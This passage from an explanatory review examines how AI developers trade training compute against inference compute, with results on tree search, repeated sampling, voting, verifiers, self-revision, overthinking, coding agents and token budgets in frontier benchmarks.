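Epoch AI compared this with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A model trained on about 10 trillion tokens uses as much compute for inference as for training once it has generated 30 trillion tokens. A year of inference at OpenAI's rate would therefore take roughly as much compute as training, although the comparison treats all of OpenAI's traffic as if one model handled it.

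Both derivations assume that the developer wants a fixed level of performance, knows how many uses to expect, and pays the same for a FLOP in training as in inference. In practice, nobody knows the demand in advance, and a cheaper or better model attracts more use. Memory limits can make inference more expensive per FLOP, while falling hardware prices favour inference because most of it happens after training. Developers also run many experiments besides the final training run, which the formulas leave out.

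The trade only has to hold near the point the developer chooses. It fails if the developer has already used every known way to reduce inference compute, as when a Hex program's search tree is already down to one node. After that, inference compute grows with traffic and can take most of the compute budget. The incentive to balance training and inference is also fairly weak. At Jones's rate, a developer who uses three times as much compute on inference as on training uses only about 21% more in total than the minimum. At ten times as much, the excess is about 92%.

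### Five techniques compared

Search in Hex is only one example of using inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques across games, images, code and language, and estimated how far each could shift compute between training and inference without changing performance.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
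| Smaller model, more training data | 16× | 5× | Only saves inference compute |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40× | 40× | Disappears near perfect play |
| Pruning | About 10× | About 10× | Only saves inference compute |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Extrapolated well beyond the data |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10× | 28× | Gains level off |
| Chain of thought | Not measured | Not measured | Too little data |

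Pruning removes the parameters that matter least. In one version, the developer trains a model, deletes the parameters with the smallest values, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. Deleting 20% of the remaining parameters in each round until 10% of the original number are left takes about 4.5 times as much training compute as a single run. The final model needs about a tenth of the original model's inference compute.

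For tree search, Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiments and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute changed with the level of play. For weak players, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required slightly more than 40 times as much inference compute. For strong players, using 40 times as much training compute reduced the inference compute needed by a factor of only about 13. Without search, larger networks could get no closer to perfect play than about −500 Elo, so further improvement required search. At perfect play, only one combination of training and inference compute was efficient, so neither could be substituted for the other. Jones's factor of 15 is probably best read as an average over this range.

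The largest trade in the table comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solves programming-contest problems by generating many candidate programs. If AlphaCode can submit all of them, a small model with a million times as many samples might match one trained with a thousand times more compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in this figure because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data. Results for an easier set of mathematics problems levelled off as the number of samples grew. AlphaCode's results also level off if it can submit only ten programs, because its filter doesn't always pick the best ones. The possible trade then shrinks to 28 times as much inference compute for a tenth of the training compute.

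"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" (2023) gives no estimate of the tradeoff for chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps, because published experiments mostly compared using it with not using it. This gap became important when o1 appeared the following year, since reasoning models spend most of their extra inference compute on chain of thought.

Techniques can combine well if they work in different ways. In the board game Hex, the savings from changing the balance of model size and data combined almost fully with the savings from search. Pruning and training a smaller model both reduce the number of parameters, so using one probably leaves less for the other to save. Tree search and repeated sampling also overlap, because both run the model many times. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 in most cases. A factor of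 100 is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### A small language model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested this substitution directly in language models. They ran a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. The model either revised its answer several times or used a learned scorer to guide a search over solution steps. Models of that time were poor at revising and checking their own work, so the team first gave the model extra training for each task. Even so, the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones on the next attempt, so the team added a way to choose the best answer in the sequence.

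The opponent was a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, which answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues gave both models the same total FLOP for training and inference. A model with M times as many parameters costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If D is the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens that users will need over the model's lifetime, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

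M + 3 × (M − 1) × D/T.

The first term arises because the small model uses 1/M as much compute per token. The second term is the training compute saved by using the small model, and the 3 is again the ratio of training compute to inference compute per token. For M = 14, the allowance differs greatly across the three loads tested.

| Tokens generated per training token (T/D) | Inference compute allowed for the small model |
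|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

Snell and colleagues split the questions into five equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the small model succeeded in 2,048 attempts. When the models are used lightly, the small model can use a great deal of inference compute on each question, and it generally beat the large one on easy and medium questions. With heavy use, it still won on easy questions but lost on harder ones. On the hardest group, extra inference compute made almost no difference, while the larger model did better.

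The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It predates reasoning models, and it used the known answers to sort questions by difficulty without counting the compute for this. It shows that a small model with extra inference compute can match a large model that answers immediately, but in practice, an operator could give the large model extra inference compute too.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

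Snell and colleagues started from models that already existed, but a developer who plans to draw many samples could train a different model instead. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Under this rule, a model with a given amount of training compute predicts text best when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule does not account for the compute used in inference.

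Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added inference to the calculation with what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. One version predicts a model's loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to find the right answer in k samples:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the team fitted the other constants to data. The terms for N and D also appear in the Chinchilla formula, but the last term is new.

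Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND floating-point operations, and drawing k samples from it takes 2Nk per token of output. Roberts and colleagues set a separate limit on each instead of minimising their sum, so their results can be used to choose a model for two given compute budgets, but not to divide money between training and inference. A smaller model leaves room for more training data and more samples within these limits, while a larger one makes each sample better. In their fits, the best models were far smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and were trained on far more data. The best models were even smaller under a second version of the law, which predicts accuracy instead of loss.

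They tested this on 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 new ones that they trained on unusually large amounts of data. The eight tasks were simple enough for models of this size, such as completing a sentence or answering elementary science questions. They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of several attempts. With equal budgets, the best of the 21 new models beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks.

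The largest gap in percentage points on an established benchmark was on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. A model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% coverage with a budget of about 27 samples, while a model with 455 million parameters reached 27.3% with a budget of about two. The smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 20, as calculated from the 6ND rule.

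After the main training run, developers usually train a model further on examples of the tasks it should do. Roberts and colleagues did this with three sets of science questions, and small models trained on a lot of data still did better. On one set, SciQ, the best small model scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model. The further training somewhat lowered the recommended amount of data for the main run, which fits earlier evidence that heavily trained small models are harder to adapt. The team did not test reinforcement learning, the step that produces reasoning models.

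Coverage also favors small models, because it gives full credit if any one of 27 answers is correct and ignores how a user would find that answer. The largest model in the experiment was about a hundredth the size of the 100-billion-parameter example used earlier, so applying the laws to commercial models is a long extrapolation.

Developers had already begun training smaller models on more data to save on ordinary inference. Google trained Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens, or almost 900 per parameter. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated that models were shrinking relative to the Chinchilla size by about 42% a year. He wrote the study as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He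 also cites evidence that models can't keep shrinking indefinitely, because below a certain size a model doesn't learn rare and complex tasks however much data it sees, as common tasks take up its limited capacity.

### An exchange rate from released models

Ruiloba Portilla also used published results from commercial and open models to look for the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute. He grouped the models by estimated training compute and compared how many tokens they used on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each level of token use, he averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70%, the group trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, and the group trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

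The two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, not the 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) that he gives. A factor of 14.4 is still within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks, where cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. It is also very close to Jones's factor of 15 for Hex, but that is probably a coincidence.

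Ruiloba Portilla measured inference in tokens rather than FLOP. A model trained with ten times less compute is usually smaller, so it takes less compute to generate each token. If it is smaller by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), as it would be when developers increase data in step with parameters, the gap in inference compute is only about 4.6 times. The training figures for most closed models are outside estimates with wide margins of error. The groups also mix models from different companies and dates, so better training methods could account for part of the difference.

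A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released together with downloadable parameters. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and they activate 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters per token, respectively, so they use similar amounts of compute to generate a token. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from longer reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens added about five times as many points for the larger model as for the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests models as customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model benefits most on tasks already within its reach. This is plausible but far from firmly established,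 because the data cover only two models and two effort settings.

### Where substitution stops

In the GPQA data and three other benchmarks that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off for models from every period as token use grew. Newer models could usually benefit from more tokens before their scores levelled off. Groups of models with more training compute generally scored higher at the same number of tokens, so the best results needed a lot of both training compute and tokens.

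Repeated sampling shows why a weak model can't always catch up. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs 7 attempts for an even chance of success when p is 10%, 69 when p is 1%, and about 693,000 when p is one in a million. A tenfold drop in p requires about ten times as many attempts, and if p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. Better training that raises p from one in a million to 10% cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of about 100,000.

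Longer reasoning is less wasteful than blind repetition because a model can build on earlier steps, which can raise p itself. But the model still needs something to build on, and Snell and colleagues found almost no benefit from either search or revision on their hardest questions. Questions of fact have a similar limit, because a model that never learned a date can't work it out by thinking for longer, unless it can look it up. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that depend on specific knowledge from their general estimate.

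*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides some theoretical support for this pattern. It analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a system generates several candidate answers and a reward model (a learned scoring function) helps select one. Generating more candidates was a better use of compute than adding training data if the reward model was good and the task was easy enough. The advantage shrank as the task became harder.

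Long tasks magnify differences between models. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts, so about 135 attempts give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. A model that gets each step right half the time would need hundreds of trillions of attempts for the same chance. If a verifier can check each step, as Lean does for proofs, the weaker model can retry a failed step immediately, averaging two tries per step, or about 100 for the whole task.

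## How language models use extra compute on a question

A language model can use extra compute on one long attempt at a question, many separate attempts, or a mixture of the two. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaling" only for methods that typically leave no lasting change in the model after it answers. By that definition, AlphaProof's test-time RL counts as learning rather than scaling, because it adjusts the network's parameters.

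### A longer chain of reasoning

A language model can use extra compute on a question by writing out intermediate steps, within a length limit, before the final answer it gives the user. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation in the pass that produces each token, so if it answers immediately, it has only a few passes to do all the work. If it writes out its steps first, it has more passes, and each can use the earlier results.

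Operators usually control the length of a model's reasoning through an effort setting. Researchers can also control it with a technique called budget forcing. If the model is about to finish early, the software appends the word "Wait", which sets off more reasoning. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight reasoning models answer questions with and without a chain of reasoning. On the science questions of GPQA, reasoning raised Qwen3's score from 37.0% to 55.8% and InternS1's from 37.3% to 64.4%. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3's score rose from 25.0% to 58.3% and InternS1's from 11.1% to 38.9%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning slightly, because developers trained both models to reason before answering.

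### Several attempts: coverage and selection

An operator can also submit the same question k times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. As before, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The user needs a single answer, though, so something has to choose among the attempts:

final accuracy = coverage × chance of picking a correct attempt when there is one.

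Take a problem that the model solves 5% of the time.

| Attempts | Coverage | Accuracy if selection never fails | Accuracy if selection finds a correct attempt half the time | Accuracy if selection is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | No selection needed | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 20.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 49.7% | 5.0% |

The last column stays at 5% because one in twenty attempts is correct, however many there are. Picking a correct answer also gets no easier as k grows, since 100 attempts include about 95 wrong answers and 5 correct ones.

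The formula applies to a single problem, but a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it will solve about 99.4% of them at least once in 100 attempts. If it has a 50% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is also 5%, but it can never solve more than 10% of them, however many attempts it makes.

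The classic measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. To estimate coverage for smaller numbers of attempts, they counted the correct ones in the whole batch. If C of N attempts are correct, the chance that k of them drawn at random include a correct one is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

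On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs from GitHub, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance on every issue, ten attempts per issue would have solved 82%. The actual share solved rose far more slowly because the issues ranged from easy to nearly hopeless, and additional attempts solved only a few more of the hard ones at a time.

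Weak models gained the most in relative terms. After 10,000 attempts per problem, Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, raised its coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-contest problems. The much smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, though some of that rise may come from lucky guesses because only the final answer counted. All eight Pythia models tested solved none of the contest problems. For most of the models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit coverage with the formula exp(a × k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants, but the fit was looser than for training scaling laws.

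### Choosing by vote

In a vote, the software returns the most common final answer among all the attempts, ignoring their reasoning. This requires no further model calls. Voting works even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers vary enough. If 30% of attempts give the correct answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, the vote will usually return the correct one.

As the number of attempts grows, majority voting converges on the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to return it. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct, while coverage keeps rising. A correct answer that appears in 5% of attempts adds to coverage but rarely wins the vote.

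On the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts often produced correct answers that their selection methods failed to pick. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% at 10,000. They tried selecting the final answer by a plain vote, by taking the attempt that a reward model scored highest, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

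Voting also needs answers that software can compare, and two essays that make the same point will not match word for word. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) addresses this by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouping similar responses, and returning one from the largest group. On open-ended text, this did no better than a single response, because the responses didn't differ enough in quality for any choice among them to matter.

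### Choosing with a verifier

The software checks every attempt and returns one that passes, or the one with the highest score. With an exact check, such as Lean's for proofs, final accuracy equals coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct attempt), but most checks are less reliable.

Software tests are a middle case. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. In another programming set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite depends on using the benchmark's own tests to identify good fixes, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests.

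When no test exists, the verifier is often a reward model or another language model that acts as a judge. If its scores are imperfect, more attempts can make the final answer worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes how this happens when the system picks the highest-scoring answer. With many attempts, accuracy depends on whether the very highest scores belong to correct or wrong answers. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves, and that correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Accuracy rises over the first few attempts because correct answers have the higher average. As attempts increase further, a wrong answer becomes likely to outscore every correct one, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero.

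The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2 × (σw − σc)²)),

where μc and μw are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations, which measure spread. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, that happens at about 23 attempts. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it takes about 270,000. A small flaw in the verifier can therefore go unnoticed in a modest test and still ruin a very large one.

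Even when a flawed verifier favours correct answers among the highest scores, extra attempts reduce the failure rate slowly. The rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts if the verifier is perfect, but only as a power of that number if the scores follow bell curves. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that estimates the two score curves from the scores alone and stops sampling when it predicts a decline. Their tests on synthetic data and real reward-model scores agreed with the theory.

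### Critique and revision

In this method, a model answers the question, critiques its answer, and then writes a new version based on the question, the answer and the critique. The user gets the revised answer, or the first one if the model finds nothing wrong with it. The attempts are no longer independent, so the second can build on the first or make it worse.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, set out when this is worth doing. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong first answers that end up correct, and d the share of correct first answers that end up wrong. Revision changes accuracy by

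(1 − p) × r − p × d,

which is positive exactly when p is below r / (r + d).

If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones, it raises accuracy only when the model starts below 80% (0.20 / 0.25). A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right repairs 8 of its 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of its 60 correct ones, so its score rises to 65. A model that starts at 90 repairs 2 and spoils 4.5 on average, so its score drops to 87.5. A more accurate model has more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair, so at the same repair rate it must spoil a smaller share of its correct answers for revision to help.

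When Snell and colleagues had a model revise its answers, it changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. For a model that was right half the time, revision at that error rate would help only if it also corrected more than 38% of the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues observed much smaller effects in current models. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corrected 2 of its 14 wrong answers and kept all 46 correct ones. One of the two corrections replaced an empty answer, because the first attempt had run out of tokens. Qwen3-Next-80B corrected none of its 29 wrong answers and got 1 of its 31 correct ones wrong on revision. Revision rarely changed whether an answer was correct, and the counts are too small to tell reliably whether it helps or hurts either model.

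Outside information can raise r. For example, an error message from a failed program gives the model information it couldn't get by rereading its own work.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can revise its answer as it reasons, so a long chain of reasoning can lead it to abandon a correct answer. Researchers call this overthinking. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (April 2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked for it in two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. They tested the models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, using budget forcing to set the length of reasoning at values from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

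| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

On GPQA, R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. The best length depended on the difficulty of the problem. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

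These curves clearly flatten, but it is less clear that they decline. R1-32B's loss of 0.9 points on AIME is about half a problem out of 60, and its loss on GPQA is about 5 questions out of 198. The paper's count of changed answers also doesn't fit its accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onwards, the paper lists 79 changes from correct to wrong and 24 from wrong to correct, which would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, but the score on that test barely moved.

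Forcing a model to continue after it has finished may also lower accuracy in itself. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with forced length and then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive. Zhou and colleagues therefore also looked at long answers that R1-32B wrote without being forced, and found that accuracy fell with length there too. But a model naturally writes more on harder problems, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

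Caldarella and colleagues cut each finished reasoning chain after every step, made the model answer from what it had written so far, and checked whether it had been right at any point. Qwen3 reached the correct answer but ended on a wrong one in 22.1% of its chains on GPQA and 33.3% on AIME 2025. Stopping every chain at its first correct answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 22 percentage points on GPQA, to 77.9%, and by about 33 points on AIME, to 91.7%.

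Stopping at that point requires the answer key. The higher figures are therefore a kind of coverage, counting whether the correct answer appears anywhere along one chain rather than in any of several separate attempts. On a four-option test like GPQA, a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes land on the correct option by luck. Luck doesn't fully explain the problem, which in tests with images was more common when models wrote their own answers (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%). An operator without the answer key could instead end the chain once the answer has stayed the same for five steps. In the image tests, this rule roughly halved the chain's length but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

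A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites five other studies in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer. The pattern is common, but the 12,000-token peak was found in two fairly small models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used as many as 94,834 tokens on one mathematics problem in the development tests for Yang and colleagues' study. Zhou and colleagues caution that proprietary systems may behave differently.

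### Tree search over partial solutions

In tree search, a model proposes next steps and a scorer rates the partial solutions. After each round, the software continues only the partial solutions with the highest scores, and at the end it returns the finished answer that scored best. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a more elaborate version of this method.

Suppose the software keeps four partial solutions and requests four continuations of each, so the model writes 16 steps per round. A ten-step solution then takes about 160 steps, the same as 16 complete independent attempts, plus the compute needed for scoring. The search uses those steps to extend the partial solutions that score best, whereas independent attempts continue to the end even after a bad first step.

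The scorer is the weak point because it has to rate partial work before the result is known. If it keeps the correct branch 95% of the time in each round, that branch has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds. A less accurate scorer can easily cancel the method's advantage over separate attempts.

### Agents that act and read the results

An agent gets a task and a set of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes an action, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next action. The loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. The outcome may be a written answer, but often it is something else, such as a repaired program or a booked meeting.

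More compute lets an agent take more actions, read more results, undo some mistakes and hand parts of the work to other copies of the model. This should work better than blind repetition, since the agent can learn from what has already gone wrong. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings to compare the two approaches on tasks where solutions vary in quality.

On this scale, the gain from repeated independent attempts follows a simple formula. If one player submits the best of k attempts and another the best of m, and all the attempts come from the same source, each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. The first player therefore wins with probability k / (k + m), which is an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(k/m), or 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On four benchmarks, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex improved no faster than independent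 attempts after a few compactions, in which the software replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary. With a large budget, it was better to split the tokens among several fresh sessions than to continue a single one.

Running several sessions again raises the problem of choosing the best result. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a mixed set of agent tasks. It found that the gains from longer runs reached a plateau, while parallel runs produced good results that the models then failed to pick out. Whole runs are hard to score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) shows a set of 180 candidate scores, of which 139 lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so the scores barely separated good candidates from bad ones. And if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, the operator can't simply discard that attempt and use another.

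### Five cheap models against a stronger one

Several attempts by a weak model might replace one by a strong model if each attempt is cheap enough. In an early example, Brown and colleagues solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total with five DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempts per issue, compared with 24.0% for $39 with one GPT-4o attempt per issue. But they used the benchmark's tests to identify the successful attempts and didn't count any cost for doing so.

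In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a stricter comparison, a benchmark called SELF-POT. Its 350 tasks are 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems from the contest site AtCoder, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 command-line jobs. The team sealed the set before testing so that nobody could pick tasks where extra compute helped. They tested five cheap models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. The reference was a single attempt at each task by Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model from Anthropic.

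On mathematics and programming, the cheap models worked in up to four ways:

- one answer;
- two answers, with a vote in mathematics and a check against public examples in programming;
- three answers, with the same model as judge;
- an answer, a critique and a revision (only Flash and Qwen3-Next had room for this).

Yang and colleagues counted every model call toward the total, including calls for judging and critique. A single answer could already use up to 131,072 tokens, so any gain came on top of long reasoning.

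The programming results depended on how the system chose among its answers. Contest problems come with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, but solutions are graded on hidden tests. With one answer per problem, the five models solved 419 of 500 problems (100 per model). With three answers and a judge, they solved only 376, even though at least one answer was correct for 457. Coverage was therefore 91.4%, and the judge picked a correct answer in 82.3% of the cases that had one, so 75.2% of the problems were solved.

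In 64 of the 81 cases where the system had a correct program but didn't submit it, it submitted nothing, rather than a wrong program, because the process ended without a valid choice. Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the saved programs. Submitting the first non-empty program whenever the judge gave no usable answer raised the number of problems solved from 376 to 437. Ignoring the judge and submitting the program that passed the most public examples raised it to 453 and reduced the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect programs to choose from, selecting by public examples gave a correct program 94 times, compared with 61 for the judge. The team tried these rules afterwards on old attempts, so a fresh run could give somewhat different results. However, a separate run with two answers and public examples solved 450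 problems, and each model still solved every problem it had solved with one answer.

In mathematics, which has no public examples, the judge led to 186 correct submissions from 292 sets of three answers, once the system had a fallback for missing choices. Voting on the same sets led to 182. The difference is within the margin of error, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. Selection can also waste the gain from generating several answers. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted correct answers to only 30, one fewer than when it answered each problem once.

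On agent tasks, extra compute didn't raise the average score. Because actions change the environment, Yang and colleagues had the models write several plans, choose one and carry out only that one. On the app workflows, this lowered average accuracy by more than four points. Much of the fall came from runs that failed before the model carried out a plan. With two plans, GPT-OSS failed at the planning or selection stage in 117 of 160 tasks and MiniMax in 159, often because they wrote tool commands where the system expected a plan or a choice. Those runs provide almost no evidence about whether comparing plans helps. Flash mostly completed both stages, and its successful tasks rose slightly, from 78 to 82.

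Under a different procedure, Flash reviewed its progress after every two actions, and its score fell from 78 to 55. It newly solved 11 workflows but failed 34 that it had solved before. The drop remained statistically significant after correcting for the study's 44 comparisons, but each configuration ran only once per task.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with extra compute |
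|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 57 | 46 | 52 |
| Programming (100) | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| App workflows (160) | 148 | 78 | 82 |
| Command line (30) | 13 | 3 | 3 |

Programming was the only area where a cheap model matched Opus, the reference. Flash did so with a single answer, at $0.013 per problem compared with $0.028 for Opus. GPT-OSS also passed Opus, scoring 97 by choosing between two answers, but at $0.052 per problem it cost almost twice as much. However, six of Opus's seven failures came from programs that used numpy, a common mathematics library that the grading system lacked. With numpy installed, Opus scored 99 as well.

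In mathematics, using three Flash answers and a judge closed about half the gap between Flash and Opus. Flash then solved 52 problems and Opus solved 57. This cost $0.176 per problem at DeepSeek's peak price, compared with $0.103 for Opus. DeepSeek charges roughly half as much off-peak, which would lower the cost to about $0.088 and make Flash the cheaper option for someone who can accept five fewer correct answers.

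## How scores at the frontier depend on the budget per task

The comparison between Flash and Opus covered only a few levels of spending, and most published benchmarks cover just one. A tester sets a limit on tokens, time or money per task, runs every model under it and reports the share of tasks solved. A higher limit might increase that share, and might help some models more than others.

The score curve s(x) gives the score at every level of spending x, and a published benchmark score is one point on it. Suppose two models have the following curves.

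| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% |
| $10 | 55% | 45% |
| $100 | 60% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 75% |

A tester who stops at $10 per task will report that A is better by 10 points, but someone who can afford $1,000 per task would score 10 points higher with B.

Comparing models at one fixed budget is simple, but here the budget determines which model scores higher. Testers sometimes raise the budget until the score levels off and report that plateau. This works well for curves that flatten early, but a curve may still be rising when the tester runs out of money. Another option is to fix the score and compare what each model needs to reach it. A reaches 55% for $10 and B for about $46, but if the curves continue in the same way, A needs $10,000 to reach 70% and B only about $460. This method gives no cost for a model that never reaches the target.

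Measurements from 2026 suggest that the curve has not shifted uniformly to the left, as it would have if new models differed from old ones only in using compute more efficiently.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The most systematic measurements come from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

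- TerminalBench, a set of jobs on the command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software;
- FrontierMath, which has expert-level mathematics problems;
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many subjects;
- HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against lists of points that physicians wrote.

Each model made ten attempts per task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, software replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. An attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

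These limits are smaller than they look because an agent rereads its accumulated text at every step, and all of that input counts towards the total. The usual limit of 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro comes to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step.

The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget above the level that other testers typically use. Where typical budgets vary, the starting point is the highest of them. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

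| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
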